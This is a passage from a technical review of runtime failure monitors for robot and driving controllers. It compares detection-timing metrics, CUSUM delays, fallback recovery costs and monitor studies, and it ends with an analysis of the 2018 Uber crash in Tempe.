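On π0, detectors trained only on the rough score had an average AUROC of 0.34 or 0.42, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp. Its successive plans then agree closely, so the rough score is low while the robot is failing. The onset labels must have corrected this, though the preliminary training still helped.

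Ma and colleagues compare the mean alarm time in failed runs with the mean onset time. At the threshold that gave the best accuracy, FailureSpot's mean alarm on unseen tasks came before the mean onset, which they count as timely warning. Some warning is plausible, since people mark a visible departure and the activations may change sooner. But comparing means can hide late alarms. If half the alarms came five seconds before the onset and half came five seconds after it, the mean delay would be zero. Their labels make it possible to calculate the delay in each run, which would show how often the alarm came before the onset.

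### What a recovery looks like

Suppose a robot reaches for a mug and closes its gripper without grasping it at second 4, then tries again and lifts the mug at second 7. Under the FailureSpot labels, the onset is at second 4 and the recovery at second 7. The three seconds in between are a transient disturbance.

Successful and failed π0 runs can both begin with one missed grasp. They look the same until the next attempt succeeds or fails, so a monitor that raises an alarm at the first miss will interrupt some runs that were about to succeed.

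The step-by-step AUROC doesn't penalise this. A detector that scored high during those three seconds and low otherwise would match the labels perfectly, but its alarm would be false if the monitor were meant to catch only sustained change. Like FAIL-Detect, FailureSpot has no persistence rule, so a single score above its time-varying limit raises an alarm.

The same labels could help design a better rule, because the time from onset to recovery is the length of a harmless burst. Ma and colleagues do not publish the number of recoveries or their lengths.

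### Three seconds of attention to the wrong object

In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that does wait. It calculates which parts of the camera image most influence the next action. For the instruction "put the bowl on the plate", it then calculates how much of this influence comes from the bowl and plate, the strongest competing object (such as the stove), everything else in the scene, and the gripper.

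The monitor compares these four shares with those in a successful run of the same task. It stretches or compresses time to align the two runs, so that slow work does not count as a departure. One score measures how far the current run has strayed from the successful one. A second score stays high until the complete sequence of attention has appeared, which helps catch a robot that stalls. After a settling period of two seconds, the monitor stops the robot if either score remains above its limit for three seconds.

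Darwish and colleagues tested this in simulation, on ten kitchen tasks with a 20-second time limit. Four models completed every task when given the standard instruction. When the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, success fell to between 48% and 92%.

| Model | Failed runs stopped | Successful runs stopped | Median stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58 of 67 (87%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 10.3 s |
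| OpenVLA-OFT | 13 of 15 (87%) | 5 of 115 (4.3%) | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24 of 25 (96%) | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11 of 11 (100%) | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 5.0 s |

The last row is based on only 11 failures, so the true detection rate for π0.5 could be as low as 72% (at 95% confidence). The researchers chose limits meant to stop 5% of successful runs, but they claim no proven bound on that rate because they reuse the same successes for several parts of the calibration.

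Nobody marked when the failures began, so the stop times are measured from the start of the run. This is less of a drawback than usual because a robot that misreads its instruction arguably fails from the first step, so the stop time is close to the detection delay. In one run, the score was above its limit from second 2, and the monitor stopped the robot at second 5, which prevented another 15 seconds of handling the wrong object.

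In most of the failures that the monitor did not detect, the robot attended to the right object but physically missed it. Some false stops occurred in runs where attention moved to the target about a second earlier than in the reference run.

### Shortening or lengthening the wait

Darwish and colleagues report results only for a three-second wait, but their calibration formula partly shows how a different wait would affect them. For each successful run, they find the lowest score within every three-second window and keep the highest of these minima. They then set the limit so that this value falls below it in about 95% of successful runs.

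In a hypothetical successful run, the score relative to its normal spread is 4 for one second, 1.5 for the next three seconds, and close to zero the rest of the time. To avoid stopping this run, the limit must be at least 4 with a one-second wait but only 1.5 with a three-second wait, and it could be close to zero with a five-second wait. A shorter wait therefore stops severe faults sooner, but its higher limit can miss mild faults that last. A longer wait can catch milder faults but delays the earliest possible stop from second 5 to second 7.

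The median stop for π0.5 came at 5.0 seconds, the earliest the rule allows. At least 6 of its 11 stops therefore came at that time, and a shorter wait might have made them earlier. But π0.5 produces a new attention reading only once a second, so a three-second wait covers about three readings, and a one-second wait would rely on just one.

### Why a mean detection time can mislead

Studies often report the mean detection time, which is the average alarm time over the failures that the monitor caught. Because this average leaves out missed failures, a nearly useless detector can have an excellent value. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block. FIPER's score for unfamiliar observations had a mean detection time of 0.00, where 1 is the length of the longest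 run. But it caught only 15% of failures and raised false alarms in 14% of successful runs, so its alarms carried almost no information about whether a run would fail.

Time-weighted accuracy corrects this by giving each failed run a credit that shrinks as the alarm gets later. If d is the alarm time as a fraction of the longest run, the measure is

½ × [(sum of 1 − d over detected failures) / (number of failures) + share of successful runs without an alarm]

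A missed failure scores zero. A monitor scores 0.5 if it never raises an alarm or if it raises one at the first step of every run. FIPER's observation score also gets 0.50 on the block task.

The method that Römer and colleagues propose gets 0.56 there, although its mean detection time of 0.41 looks far worse. It is called velocity-field disagreement, and it uses two separately trained copies of the controller. Like diffusion policies, both copies build a plan by correcting random noise, and the score measures how much their corrections differ:

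score = average of Σ s/(1 − s) × |v₁ − v₂|²

Here v₁ and v₂ are the corrections, and s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished plan. The weight s/(1 − s) makes disagreement count more when the plan is nearly finished. With ideal models and very small steps, the score approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two copies' plans. On the researchers' hardware, the second copy added 89 milliseconds to the 170 the controller already needed for each plan.

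### Falling behind schedule

Time-weighted accuracy also makes it easier to judge the detection times that Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, report for a very simple monitor. They fit a linear formula that reads from π0.5's activations what share of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The fit needs only successful runs, because elapsed time supplies the labels. If successful runs last μ seconds on average, the score at time t is

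score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

A positive score means that the robot is behind schedule, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a limit δ.

If a robot on schedule stalls, the estimate stops falling and the score grows by 1/μ per second. The alarm goes off δμ seconds after the stall begins, regardless of when that is. With μ = 20 and δ = 0.2, this takes four seconds. A three-second stall raises no alarm, but if the robot then continues at normal speed, it stays three seconds behind, and a later stall of just over one second will set off the alarm. Several brief disturbances can therefore add up to an alarm, even if the robot recovers from each one.

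Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, and marked by hand when each failure began. They used these labels to compare scores step by step, and the probe had an AUROC of 0.788. But they measured detection times from the start of the run. In the table, each detector's limit allows false alarms in 5% of successful runs, and the last column is calculated from the published figures. Robometer is a large vision-language model that estimates progress from video.

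| Detector | Failures detected by halfway | Failures detected by the end | Mean detection time (share of run) | Time-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 19% | 64% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| SAFE, feed-forward | 8% | 77% | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| SAFE, recurrent | 37% | 72% | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Robometer | 8% | 33% | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Robometer, adapted to these tasks | 34% | 72% | 0.56 | 0.63 |

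The recurrent SAFE detector and the adapted Robometer do better than the probe, but both were trained on failed runs as well as successful ones. The probe takes 0.026 milliseconds per reading, compared with 550 for Robometer.

The closest outside comparison is Hide-and-Seek, a detector that Park and colleagues developed and also tested on π0.5 in the same simulator. It had a time-weighted accuracy of 0.66 on tasks seen in training and 0.61 on others. However, Park and colleagues set their limits for false-alarm rates of 15% to 25% instead of 5%, so the small difference from the probe is weak evidence that either detector is better. OGAM's median stopping times are 25% to 58% of its 20-second limit, but its failures often begin with the instruction, which makes early stops easier.

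### Results on physical arms

FailureSpot and OGAM have results only from simulation. Römer and colleagues also tested their method on a physical arm that placed a bowl on a plate, stacked bowls, or put a toy brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit in the background. The arm succeeded in 85 of 152 runs. They set each limit from 10 successful runs per task.

| Score | Failed runs detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | Mean detection time | Balanced accuracy | Time-weighted accuracy |
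|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity-field disagreement | 60% | 13% | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| logpZO | 90% | 51% | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| FIPER's observation score | 98% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| STAC | 4% | 17% | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Time-weighted accuracy ranks logpZO highest, although logpZO would have interrupted half of the successful runs, because the measure counts time from the start of the run. If a robot drops the brick three-quarters of the way through, an immediate alarm gets a credit of only 0.25, while an alarm at the first step, when nothing is wrong, gets the full credit of 1. With onset labels, an engineer could count time from the onset of the failure and treat earlier alarms as false.

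The same question applies to the physical results for Hide-and-Seek. The detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.97 and a time-weighted accuracy of 0.88 on kitchen tasks it had not seen. If Park and colleagues use the formula above, these figures imply that its alarms came on average about a fifth of the way through the run. That is excellent if the robot usually went wrong in the first few seconds, but suspicious if it usually went wrong later. For their simulated runs, they had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, mark the onset of failure from video, and the alarms came close to the marked onset.

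Bhardwaj and colleagues marked the onset of failure by hand in 20 physical runs for each of six tasks, but they report only AUROC. The probe's AUROC was 0.78 overall and 0.87 for stacking blocks. For pouring coffee beans without spilling any, it was 0.26, far below chance. They suggest that a few spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations. Yet a probe trained only on other tasks had an AUROC of 0.84 on the same task. This large difference suggests that 20 runs are too few to judge a single task.

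## After the alarm: whether detection comes in time to prevent harm

An alarm prevents nothing by itself. Something has to take over from the learned controller, usually a fallback controller, which is a simpler and more trusted controller or a safe stop, and it needs time to bring the system back under control. The alarm is early enough only if

detection delay + switching time + recovery time ≤ time budget

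The time budget starts at the onset, and the intervention must be complete before it ends.

Suppose that a clouded lens makes a car drift sideways at 0.5 metres per second, with 0.9 metres between its wheels and the next lane. The wheels will reach that lane in 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 seconds. Switching to the fallback takes 0.2 seconds and stopping the drift takes another 0.6, which leaves one second, or 20 steps, for detection.

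If the monitor's score rises by one standard deviation when the drift begins, a CUSUM with a guaranteed average of 83 minutes between false alarms takes about 1.15 seconds to detect it, by Lorden's formula. That brings the total to 1.95 seconds, by which time the car has already crossed the line. If the engineer accepts a guaranteed average of only 8 minutes between false alarms, the detection delay falls to 0.92 seconds and the total to 1.72 seconds, just within the time available.

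### The alarms that come late

Even when the mean detection delay is short enough to prevent harm, some alarms may come too late, and early alarms in other incidents do not make up for them. Suppose one test always takes 0.95 seconds, which is soon enough to keep the car in its lane. A second test that takes 0.5 seconds in four incidents out of five and 2 seconds in the fifth has a shorter mean delay, 0.8 seconds, but in one incident out of five its alarm comes too late to keep the car in its lane.

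CUSUM's delays vary a lot because noise can keep the sum low for a while after the onset. The next table roughly estimates how often the alarm would miss the one-second limit, by treating the sum as continuous random motion. It also gives Lorden's guaranteed minimum for the average time to a false alarm, and Siegmund's longer estimate.

| CUSUM threshold | Mean time between false alarms | Mean delay | Total with switching and recovery | Alarms that come too late |
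|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | 83 minutes guaranteed, about 9 hours expected | 1.15 s | 1.95 s | 60% |
| 9.65 | about 83 minutes expected | 0.98 s | 1.78 s | 40% |
| 9.2 | 8 minutes guaranteed, about 54 expected | 0.92 s | 1.72 s | 35% |
| 7.35 | about 8 minutes expected | 0.75 s | 1.55 s | 20% |

With a threshold of 9.2, the mean delay satisfies the inequality, but the car still leaves its lane in about a third of incidents. About 99% of alarms come within 2.2 seconds, so 99% reliability would require a budget of 3 seconds, or 1.5 metres of clearance. Lowering the threshold until 99% of alarms came within one second would cause a false alarm about every seven seconds.

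These figures assume independent scores. If feedback makes the scores strongly correlated, the mean delay alone could be 13 seconds, and no usable threshold would raise the alarm in time to save the car.

### Deadlines from a standard and from the car's position

Car makers already use a similar inequality. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Detecting the fault and reacting to it must together take less time than this interval. In the example, the interval is 1.8 seconds and the reaction takes 0.8 seconds.

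A statistical test is hard to fit into the inequality because it has no maximum delay. A routine that checks a sensor's voltage every 10 milliseconds will find a dead sensor within 10 milliseconds. CUSUM can take longer than any limit an engineer sets, though the probability of this shrinks as the limit grows. An engineer could put a high percentile of the delay into the inequality, or add a simple check with a fixed limit, such as one on the distance to the lane marking. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. If fog causes a network to make errors while every component works as designed, a companion standard, ISO 21448, applies instead.

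A fixed interval has to cover the worst situation, whereas reachability methods calculate a deadline from the present one. They work out which positions and speeds the car could reach under the worst disturbances the engineer allows for, and find the last moment at which the fallback can still keep all of them safe. For a steady sideways drift the calculation is short. If y is the clearance, v the drift speed and a the sideways deceleration that the fallback can achieve, then

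deadline for the alarm = (y − v²/2a)/v − switching time

The fallback in the example stops a drift of 0.5 metres per second in 0.6 seconds, so a is 0.83 metres per second squared. The car moves another 0.15 metres while it recovers, and the deadline is 1.3 seconds. The simple inequality gave one second because it assumed that the car drifts at full speed throughout the recovery. The extra 0.3 seconds would reduce the share of late alarms at a threshold of 9.2 from about 35% to about 16%.

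The deadline changes quickly with the drift speed. At one metre per second, the recovery uses 0.6 metres, which leaves only 0.1 seconds (two steps) for detection. A monitor could recalculate the deadline at every step and lower its threshold when little time remains. It would then give more false alarms on narrow roads, where the car is always close to something. It would also need the car's position, which a clouded camera may not provide.

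Lin and colleagues measure timeliness as the number of steps between the alarm and the safety violation. Their monitor predicts the car's path five steps ahead and raises an alarm if the predicted distance to an obstacle is too small, so it can give at most five steps of warning. At 20 steps a second, that is 0.25 seconds, but the fallback in the example needs 0.8 seconds. Predicting further ahead would give more warning but would be less accurate.

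Their monitor allows for prediction errors with a safety allowance, which it widens after the predictions have been too optimistic. The allowance comes with a guarantee that holds even in unfamiliar conditions, but only on average over time. They aim for the allowance to be too small at no more than 10% of steps. With their settings, the proven limit for a run of T steps is

0.1 + 0.105/(0.005T)

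For a 200-step run, the longest in one of the two tests, this is about 20%, or 41 steps. Under the theorem, those 41 steps could still be consecutive and end in a crash.

### A simpler rule for streaming video

There is more time to detect drift when a late switch harms only picture quality. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied Pensieve, a learned controller that chooses the resolution of each chunk of a streamed video, with each chunk lasting about four seconds. The fallback is a much simpler rule based on how much video the player has stored. Pensieve does better than this rule on networks like those in its training data, but usually worse on others, sometimes by a large margin.

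Rotman and colleagues compared three signals for switching. The first flags unusual sequences of download speeds. The second measures how much five separately trained copies of the controller differ in their choice of next action, and the third measures how much five networks differ in their predictions of future quality. For the last two, the monitor discards the two outputs furthest from the average so that a single outlying network cannot cause an alarm.

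All three use persistence rules. The download-speed monitor switches to the simple rule after three flagged decisions in a row, or roughly 12 seconds of video. Whether this is fast enough depends on how much video the player has stored. If Pensieve keeps choosing a resolution at which each four-second chunk takes six seconds to download, the store shrinks by two seconds per chunk, so three flagged decisions use up six seconds. A player with 20 seconds stored will keep playing, but one with five seconds will freeze. The monitor may also need several chunks before it flags anything, because each input summarises recent download speeds.

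To compare the signals fairly, Rotman and colleagues adjusted the thresholds until all three systems delivered the same viewing quality under training conditions. This equalises the total quality lost to false alarms, which is more useful than equalising their number because switching unnecessarily for one chunk reduces quality less than switching for the rest of a film. They describe their findings as preliminary. Switching when the signals indicated uncertainty seemed to keep most of Pensieve's advantage while limiting the damage on unfamiliar networks, but the choice of signal made a large difference.

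### A quadcopter and a broomstick

*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) proposes an emergency stop as the response to an alarm. Each controller learns together with a world model, a network that predicts observations over the next 16 steps. The score is the average gap between these predictions and the actual observations, so the full score for a step is available only 16 steps later. At 20 steps a second, that delay would be 0.8 seconds, although the monitor could check the first few errors sooner.

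In one experiment, a 600-gram quadcopter flying around the corners of a one-metre square was hit with a broomstick. The score rose to a clear peak, then returned to its earlier level after the quadcopter rebalanced. The disturbance was transient, since the quadcopter recovered without anyone stopping the flight, and an emergency stop that cut the motors would have made it fall. The experiment shows that the score responds to a blow, but not that a stop would have helped.

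Two simulated tests illustrate the opposite problem. When gravity rose by half, a walking figure quickly dropped to its knees, and the score rose with each fall, so an alarm at that point would have coincided with the harm. In the other test, a robot arm was holding a ball in place when a fault made its elbow turn three times as far as usual. The score rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. But it had reached 1.5 earlier in the run, while the arm was picking up the ball normally, so a fixed threshold high enough to ignore the pick-up would have missed the fault. Domberg and Schildbach also found changes that the average error could not separate from noise. They suggest monitoring individual readings, since a local fault tends to disturb only a few of them.

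### Pause, nudge, start again

A response can also begin with the mildest action and become more drastic only if the alarm persists. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2025), the robot first pauses for four or five seconds, then moves its arm slightly, and finally returns to a starting position from which it has succeeded before.

The researchers covered the robots' cameras, hid or moved the target, and caused other disturbances. An arm that had to reach a door handle failed in all 20 disturbed trials without the monitor and succeeded in 15 of 20 with it. A second arm, which had to put a toy apple in a bowl, succeeded in 12 of 25 disturbed trials without the monitor and 15 of 25 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. It succeeded in only 14 of 25 trials without any disturbance, so even perfect recovery could not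 have raised its success rate much further.

| Response | Door handle: successes per attempt | Bowl: successes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 of 48 | 3 of 37 |
| Small movement | 3 of 45 | 2 of 31 |
| New start | 9 of 42 | 7 of 29 |

Pausing to see whether a disturbance would pass rarely worked. In the bowl task, disturbances lasted five to eight seconds, so a pause of four or five seconds would often have ended too soon. A slightly longer pause might have made some of the later responses unnecessary.

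False alarms were the other reason for the many attempts. The monitor has no persistence rule, so a single unusual image triggers an alarm. In a separate test on the door task, 74% of its alarms were correct and it caught 82% of the abnormal images. These figures imply that it also flagged about 7.5% of normal images, or roughly one per second at 15 images a second. Many of these false alarms came from motion blur. Requiring several flagged images in a row would probably have removed many of them and delayed detection by only a fraction of a second, which would have been acceptable in these tasks.

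### When acting on an alarm is worth it

The robot trials compared runs with and without recovery, but no two runs were alike. In a simulator, each response can be tried from the same moment of alarm. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) did this for two vision-language-action controllers, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tabletop tasks with altered conditions. They saved the complete state of each run every 8 or 10 steps and started 128,340 new runs from these states. In each new run, the controller either continued or first carried out a scripted recovery, in which the arm freezes, releases anything it is holding, and pulls back before the controller resumes.

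A saved state counts as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success within the remaining time is at least 50%. The time budget ends at the last recoverable state, which depends on the response available.

OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 runs. Of these failures, 14 contained a recoverable state if the controller could only continue, and 34 did if it could also switch to the scripted recovery. In the other 32, neither response would have reached the 50% level from any saved state, so even an immediate alarm would have been too late for these two responses. Where a recoverable state existed, the last one typically came at step 64 of 220 with the script available and at step 44 without it. A monitor that detects when the robot's hand has stopped making progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average in failed runs.

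A monitor whose alarms come late isn't necessarily poor, because the chance to recover often ends early. In each set of OpenVLA-OFT runs, an alarm at a random moment would also have come after the last recoverable state in about 73% of recoverable failures.

The script did not always help. For π0.5, 25 of 55 failures contained a recoverable state under each response, but the last recoverable state came earlier with the script. In a version of OpenVLA-OFT deliberately weakened with noise, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 of 87. A fallback can interrupt a controller that was about to correct itself, so the fallback needs testing from the states where alarms occur.

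Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then asked when it pays to stop a run and start again. They measure cost in resets, with a typical successful run costing a tenth of a reset in time. Stopping pays if the share of successful runs with a false alarm stays below

f* = [p/(1 − p)] × d × s / c

where p is the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures detected, s the running cost saved by each detection, and c the extra cost of a false alarm.

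For OpenVLA-OFT and the progress monitor, p is 13.7% and d is 88%. An alarm at step 133 saves the remaining 87 steps, equivalent to 0.09 resets. A false alarm adds the equivalent of 1.24 resets, because someone has to reset the scene and the robot has to repeat the task. The limit on false alarms is therefore 1.0% of successful runs. The monitor's threshold was meant to give a rate of 5%, but the actual rate was 7.25%. Acting on its alarms added the equivalent of 0.08 resets to each completed task. Even for a detector that recognised every failure at the first step, the limit would be only 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the controller and the timing of the false alarms.

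None of the real monitors clearly beat doing nothing in any of 15 comparisons, yet they passed standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 verdicts. One reason for this mismatch is that every failure in the study lasted until the time limit. A score that only counts how long a run has lasted therefore separates failures from successes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but is useless for preventing failures.

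Responding to alarms with the scripted recovery instead of a reset reduced the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13. Stopping also became more attractive when failures were common. In the weakened conditions, a monitor modelled on SAFE saved money in three of six tests.

However, the result depends heavily on how much harm a failure does. In this study a failed run wastes time but breaks nothing. If each failure also caused damage, and an alarm at step 133 still came early enough to prevent it, the same formula would favour the progress monitor once the damage was equivalent to about 0.6 resets. The damage from dropped glassware could easily exceed that, as could the damage from almost any failure of a car. The study supports the narrower conclusion that an engineer cannot judge a monitor without knowing how serious each kind of error is and which responses are still possible when the alarm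 comes. The evidence also comes entirely from simulation, with only one scripted recovery.

### A better controller can weaken its monitor

The failures that a monitor has to catch also change when developers improve the controller. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested this with five versions of a learned driving controller, taken from successive stages of training. Each version drove through 2,400 scenarios in the CARLA simulator. The monitor, which stayed the same throughout, used a laser scanner to look for obstacles and could apply the brakes. It had no drift test, but the problem applies to any monitor that stays the same while its controller changes.

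When a run without the monitor ended in a crash, the researchers replayed it exactly and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds. At its top speed of 50 km/h, the car travels 28 metres in that time. It needs 12 metres to stop when braking hard at 8 metres per second squared, which leaves about 1.1 seconds to detect the obstacle and engage the brakes.

Coverage is the share of these crashes that the monitor prevented. The table compares the second version of the controller with the fifth, which had more training.

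| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The fifth version was safer on its own but more dangerous with the monitor in all four kinds of traffic. It had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could also have prevented, and a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent. On average, crashes with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. An engineer who assumed that the coverage measured with the second version still applied would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

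These controllers were far too immature for road use, and all five versions came from a single training run, so the study doesn't show how common the effect is. Terrosi and colleagues present the study as proof that the effect can happen. The remedy is to test the controller and monitor together after every update. A drift monitor also needs new calibration runs, since its scores in normal operation may change when the controller is updated.

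The set-up favoured the monitor in one respect, because its false alarms could not cause braking. The monitor raised false alarms on 0.4% to 1% of safe frames, or one every 10 to 25 seconds on average at 10 frames a second. On a real road, braking that often would annoy passengers and could cause rear-end collisions.

### The crash in Tempe

Uber faced the same problem with false alarms when it tested automated cars in Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of them killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's perception and planning system had no drift test, so the crash is not direct evidence of how well such tests work, but it shows in unusual detail how the time available to act can run out.

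The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) crash report, except for the entries at 1.5 and 0.2 seconds, which come from *Blind Spot*, a secondary account of the case.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The safety driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system first detects the pedestrian, with the car travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) |
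| 5.6 to 1.2 | It classifies her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 1.5 | It plans to steer around her, treating her as stationary |
| 1.2 | It determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | The system alerts the driver |
| 0.02 | The driver begins to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The system tracked the pedestrian for 5.6 seconds but never predicted her path correctly. According to *Blind Spot*, it restarted its tracking each time it reclassified her, so it did not detect that she was moving into the car's path.

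The delay between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds before impact was deliberate. Uber's engineers had programmed the car to wait one second before braking when it detected an emergency, because they worried that false alarms would make it brake violently. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the driver could take over. The design also ruled out emergency braking just to soften the impact of an unavoidable collision.

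The car was travelling at 40 mph and was about 21 metres from the pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had started braking then, with 0.2 seconds for the brakes to engage and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 19 mph instead of 39. A one-second wait would be harmless for a robot reaching into a bowl, but here it left only 0.2 seconds, the time assumed for the brakes to engage.

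The driver, who was the human fallback, also reacted too late, steering about a second after she looked up. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also criticised Uber for switching off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, which removed a fallback that did not depend on the driver.

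Most of the available time was lost before the one-second wait began, in the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the recognition that a collision was imminent. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own estimate, made after it had studied the crash.

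A test for inconsistent outputs could in principle have responded to the changing classifications. If it had taken two seconds to raise an alarm, 3.6 seconds would have remained before the collision, and a car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops from 45 mph in about 2.9 seconds. But classifications may also change often in harmless situations, such as when the system detects a distant cyclist at night. We don't know how often this happens, so we can't say whether a threshold low enough to trigger an alarm within two seconds would have been usable, or whether Uber's engineers would have suppressed those alarms too.
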